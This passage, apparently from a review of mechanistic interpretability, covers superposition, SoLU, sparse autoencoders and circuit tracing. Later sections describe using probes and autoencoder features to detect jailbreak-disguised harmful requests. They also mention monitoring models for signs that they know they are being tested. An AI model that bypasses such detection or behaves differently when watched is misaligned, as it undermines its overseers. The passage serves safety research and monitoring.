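Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the clean task. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large errors more, the network spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons. So networks can learn to compute in superposition, but sparse features alone do not guarantee that they will.

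### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a network fail. Superposition offers an obvious way to create one, because the output for each feature also responds slightly to many other features. An attacker can change all of those a little, and the effects add up. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension.

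*Toy Models of Superposition* left open how much superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), argued that it may be a main cause. Their evidence from a real network is indirect. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in more robust versions of the vision model ResNet18, which might mean those versions had less superposition. But Shi and colleagues report that Bereska and colleagues, using a different measure, found that the number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust.

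The clearest test is in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), for which Stevinson and colleagues trained small classifiers on artificial data and varied the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that once there were as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Superposition can therefore make small models vulnerable, but the evidence for large vision models is correlational.

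### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition mainly because it matters for safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about what the model never does. For example, they might show that none of the features for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. Checking that no feature represents deception would be the wrong test, because any model that knows about the world should represent it. A full list could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

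If each neuron stood for one feature, a list of neurons would be enough. With superposition, researchers can't even find the directions one at a time and remove each from the activations, because removing one also removes parts of others. The paper describes three ways out:

1. Train models without superposition. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations achieves this, but the loss rises. The cost might be lower in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token and can therefore afford more of them.
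2. Train a model as usual and find the feature directions afterwards, by dictionary learning.
3. Combine the two, by reducing superposition enough to make the directions easier to find.

All three seemed possible in toy models and very difficult in large language models. The sharp transitions gave some hope because they suggest that superposition can disappear completely instead of only shrinking. The paper also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

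Even with a correct list of features, one still has to know how they affect each other. Anthropic researchers later pointed out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) that superposition distorts these connections too. If two layers each store features in superposition, the calculated weight between a feature in one and a feature in the other may be mostly noise. This connection really exists in the network, but it does not help the network's performance.

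Two toy models, trained on the same task with 100 features in 20 dimensions but from different random starting points, show the effect. The useful weights were positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not reliably separate them.

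A sounder method is to remove each weight and see whether the loss rises. But Anthropic's dictionaries already had tens of millions of features, so this would mean testing at least a hundred trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues called interference weights a possible "fundamental bottleneck" for understanding a whole model, as opposed to its behaviour on one input. They thought safety researchers could probably ignore these weights if they could identify them, but were not convinced. They described the note as very preliminary and asked readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

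### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a two-neuron layer stores two features at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't interfere. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also suggests that training methods such as dropout, which randomly switches neurons off, may encourage a network to keep redundant copies of its features, which then share neurons.

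Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, with theory and experiments, that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Before training, each feature happens to correlate most with one neuron, and training strengthens that link if it also favours sparse activations. With n features and m ≥ n neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same neuron, so about n²/(2m) pairs collide. In about half of these pairs, the two features have opposite signs, so the ReLU keeps them apart and the collision lasts. That leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons, or 64 in a network with 256 features and 256 neurons. The network would need thousands of neurons to avoid nearly all of them.

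This result assumes that features never occur together, which makes sharing harmless. The accident produces the same opposite pairs as superposition, so we can't identify their cause from the pairs alone. Lecomte and colleagues presented their account as an addition to the standard one. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model.

It is also hard to tell how many neurons are truly polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron activates for several concepts, the inputs may share a word form. A neuron that appears to respond to both money and rivers might only be responding to the word "bank".

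### Evidence from larger models

Some overlap is unavoidable at the output of a language model. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 tokens using a vector of 4,096 numbers. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that this overlap helps explain why larger models have lower loss and why loss falls so regularly with size.

They changed the toy model so that some features were more common than others, and controlled the amount of superposition by training the weights to shrink or to stay near length 1. With little superposition, the model left out rare features, so its loss depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, it stored all the features, and the loss was inversely proportional to the width m across many frequency patterns. This is because when many directions spread out evenly in m dimensions, their average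 squared overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the error from interference.

In four families of open language models, the width-dependent part of the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. But Shi and colleagues note that this analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the output layer. It does not show that interference inside the network causes the improvement.

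Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in 2023, summarised in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), suggest that early layers in language models store many features in superposition, while middle layers have some neurons dedicated to high-level features. This resembles the mixture in the toy models.

The regular shapes have less support. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the invented features with ones that record whether a given word is present in a piece of internet text. Related words often occur together, so overlap between their directions can help the model reconstruct them instead of adding noise. The models arranged words in clusters of related meaning and in cycles, especially when training penalised large weights. The original toy model, whose features were mostly independent, did not explain the similar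 clusters and cycles that researchers have found in real language models.

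## After superposition: SoLU and dictionary learning

In June 2022, three months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic first tried to address superposition by training models whose features line up with neurons. By 2023 it had moved to finding the features after training.

### SoLU: making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP layers. Many transformers use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that acts on each neuron separately. The new function, SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

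SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input xᵢ by its softmax, e^xᵢ / Σⱼ e^xⱼ. The softmax values sum to 1 across the neurons. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), because the first neuron's softmax is about 0.95, and (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks, which encourages the model to align features with neurons.

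Models with SoLU alone performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU, a standard operation that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. With the LayerNorm, models of up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

Three of the researchers rated the interpretability of 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron on about 20 texts that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that neurons in larger models may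 represent subtler concepts that take longer to recognise.

SoLU also let the researchers begin to interpret the early MLP layers, where they had made almost no progress before. Many neurons there combine tokens into meaningful words. For example, one neuron responds to "die" in German, another to "die" in Dutch, and a third to "die" in Afrikaans. Neurons in late layers often do the reverse, turning words back into tokens. One responds to "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model spell out "stragglers".

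### How LayerNorm lets superposition back in

An example, which is not from the paper, shows why performance recovered. It leaves out LayerNorm's learned scaling and offset. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, 1, −1, −1). SoLU shrinks this to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), less than a third of its original length. These numbers have mean 0.19 and standard deviation 0.25, so LayerNorm turns them back into (1, 1, −1, −1), and the rest of the network receives the spread-out feature at full strength.

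LayerNorm generally gives the same output for a vector and for a shrunken copy of it. The softmax's denominator, which does the shrinking, therefore has no effect on the model's predictions. It only changes the activations that researchers see, because they read them before the LayerNorm.

One of the researchers checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by hand. After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the calculation. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to see and may hide others, so someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they had found every feature. They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that superposition exists.

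Anthropic's researchers later became more pessimistic about their rating method. Strong activations only show whether a neuron has one meaning when it is very active, and further experiments suggested that this is a poor guide to what its weaker activations mean. The problem is worst for a method like SoLU, which is designed to clean up strong activations.

### Can training make every neuron monosemantic?

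Toy models gave more encouraging results. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 features from 64 numbers, using a layer of 1,024 neurons. Networks with the same loss could have very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which suppress weak interference. Starting training with negative biases reliably made the networks highly monosemantic without increasing the loss.

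The drawback was size, because giving every feature its own neuron takes at least as many neurons as features. Simple attempts to save computation through sparsity raised the loss considerably. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

Anthropic later gave up on this approach. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported that they had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet neurons were still polysemantic. They explained why with a model that has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by its own token:

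- If the neuron responds only to feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise has to guess among three. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats.
- If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The polysemantic neuron is better. Jermyn and colleagues used squared error, which does not necessarily favor polysemantic neurons, so their result may not carry over to language models. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites studies with conflicting results on whether monosemantic neurons help or hurt performance in general.

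### How a sparse autoencoder works

The alternative is to leave the model alone and look for its feature directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network, trained on activations collected from the model. It has more units than the activation vector x has dimensions:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first line calculates how active feature i is. The vector eᵢ picks out the feature, and the bias aᵢ and the ReLU can together set weak responses to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, which form the dictionary, and a constant vector b.

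The first term of the loss L penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions dᵢ have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ long.

The loss doesn't measure whether a feature is meaningful, so researchers have to interpret each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it and at what happens when they change it.

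### From toy data to Claude 3 Sonnet

Such a network might find directions that reconstruct activations well but are not the true features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), working at the AI safety company Conjecture, tested this in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from known features, twice as many as there were dimensions. Dictionaries between one and eight times the right size recovered almost all the features. Results from a small language model were much less clear. The post tentatively estimated that a 256-dimensional space held over 100,000 features, a figure its author later regretted because many readers took it too seriously.

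Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They had a language model describe each feature and then use that description to predict the feature's activity on other text. In early layers, a dictionary twice the size of the 512-dimensional residual stream scored far higher on this test than individual coordinates or standard statistical decompositions, but the advantage almost disappeared in the final layer.

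A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, the simplest kind of language model that the 2021 methods could not decompose. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to it, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers also examined weak activations, which the SoLU ratings had left out.

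"Towards Monosemanticity" measured how much of the layer the dictionary captured by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%.

Larger dictionaries also split features more finely. A single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three features in a larger dictionary and many more in the next. Elhage and colleagues had seen something similar with SoLU, which they called neuron splitting, where one neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model corresponded to several neurons for particular characters in a larger one. Neuron splitting may reflect finer distinctions made by the larger model, but features split even when the model stays the same and only the dictionary changes, so the number of features found depends partly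 on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Others concerned deception, flattery and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without lying. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were.

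### What the dictionaries miss

The autoencoders' reconstructions of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The sparsity penalty also makes an autoencoder underestimate how active a feature is. In an example from a reader of the Conjecture post, a feature's true activity is 2 and the penalty's weight λ is 1. The loss (2 − f)² + f is then lowest when the autoencoder's estimate f is 1.5.

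Feature names can also mislead because a label based on the strongest examples, like the SoLU ratings, describes only part of what a feature does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected that most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had themselves shown that the feature also activates, more weakly, on similar bridges and other monuments.

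*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a subtler problem, feature absorption. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with L and another represents the word "lion". The autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by including the first-letter information in the "lion" feature and leaving the general feature inactive on that word. Anyone who used the general feature to find words beginning with L would then miss "lion". Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption, so making dictionaries larger does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

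Two papers also raise doubt about whether the features are the model's own. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data, whereas recovery in 2022 was nearly complete. Success on artificial data evidently depends on how researchers construct the data and train the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported similar quality scores for trained transformers and for ones with random weights. Close inspection can still reveal a difference that the usual scores don't show. Bricken and colleagues had already made the same comparison by shuffling their model's weights. In the shuffled model, they found many features for single tokens and could make little sense of the rest.

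The most influential criticism came from a practical test. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe trained directly on the activations. The probe had the advantage of labelled examples, but they hoped a few meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

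The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations removed only about half of this difference. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the reconstructions left out useful information from the activations.

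Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed a feature for harmful intent or whether the model has no single feature for it. Either way, the finding and negative results from other groups persuaded them to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. They kept the autoencoders as a tool for exploration because the features had revealed accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could detect such flaws too.

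Some of the problems may be fixable. Smith and colleagues pointed to Matryoshka autoencoders, which modify the training loss and appear to reduce absorption substantially. They also thought it was very hard to tell in advance which flaws are fundamental.

### From features to circuits and safety tests

A list of features does not show how a model uses them. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) addressed this by replacing the model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders. An autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder uses sparse features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers.

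The researchers then ran this replacement model on a prompt and drew an attribution graph, in which the nodes include active features and the arrows show how much each node contributes to the next. This gets around the nonlinear function that had blocked the 2021 method, but each graph describes only one prompt. They developed the new method on an 18-layer model and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

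The graph explains the original model only if the replacement model works the same way. A transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different computation, and the Transformer Circuits Thread published a toy model of this failure in August 2025. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post from February 2026, makes the stronger claim that training favours such errors.

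Despite these doubts, researchers now routinely use sparse autoencoders in safety work. In June 2026 Anthropic described them as a valuable tool for studying worrying behaviour, such as signs that a model knows it is being tested. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which reports the model's safety tests, researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. The main difficulty is that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

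One remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten, succeeding 74% of the time compared with 95% for ordinary features.

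In other recent work on the site, published in May 2026, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text, using a method called natural language autoencoders. In July, its researchers reported that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, in addition to a much larger amount of automatic processing.

### A return to training

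Researchers have also returned to building interpretable models, this time by restricting the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then pruned the model down to the parts it needed for a given simple task. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar loss. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which shows that the model relied on them.

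This result is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' objection to the idea that training can make every neuron monosemantic, because some parts of a small circuit for one task can still do something else in another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and looked for weights with a meaning of their own. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed its tests, far more than in ordinary models.

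The sparse models keep only some of the ability of ordinary ones, so neither result shows that developers could build a leading model this way. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, using linear maps called bridges to translate between the activations of the two. They aim to use the readable model to study the existing one.
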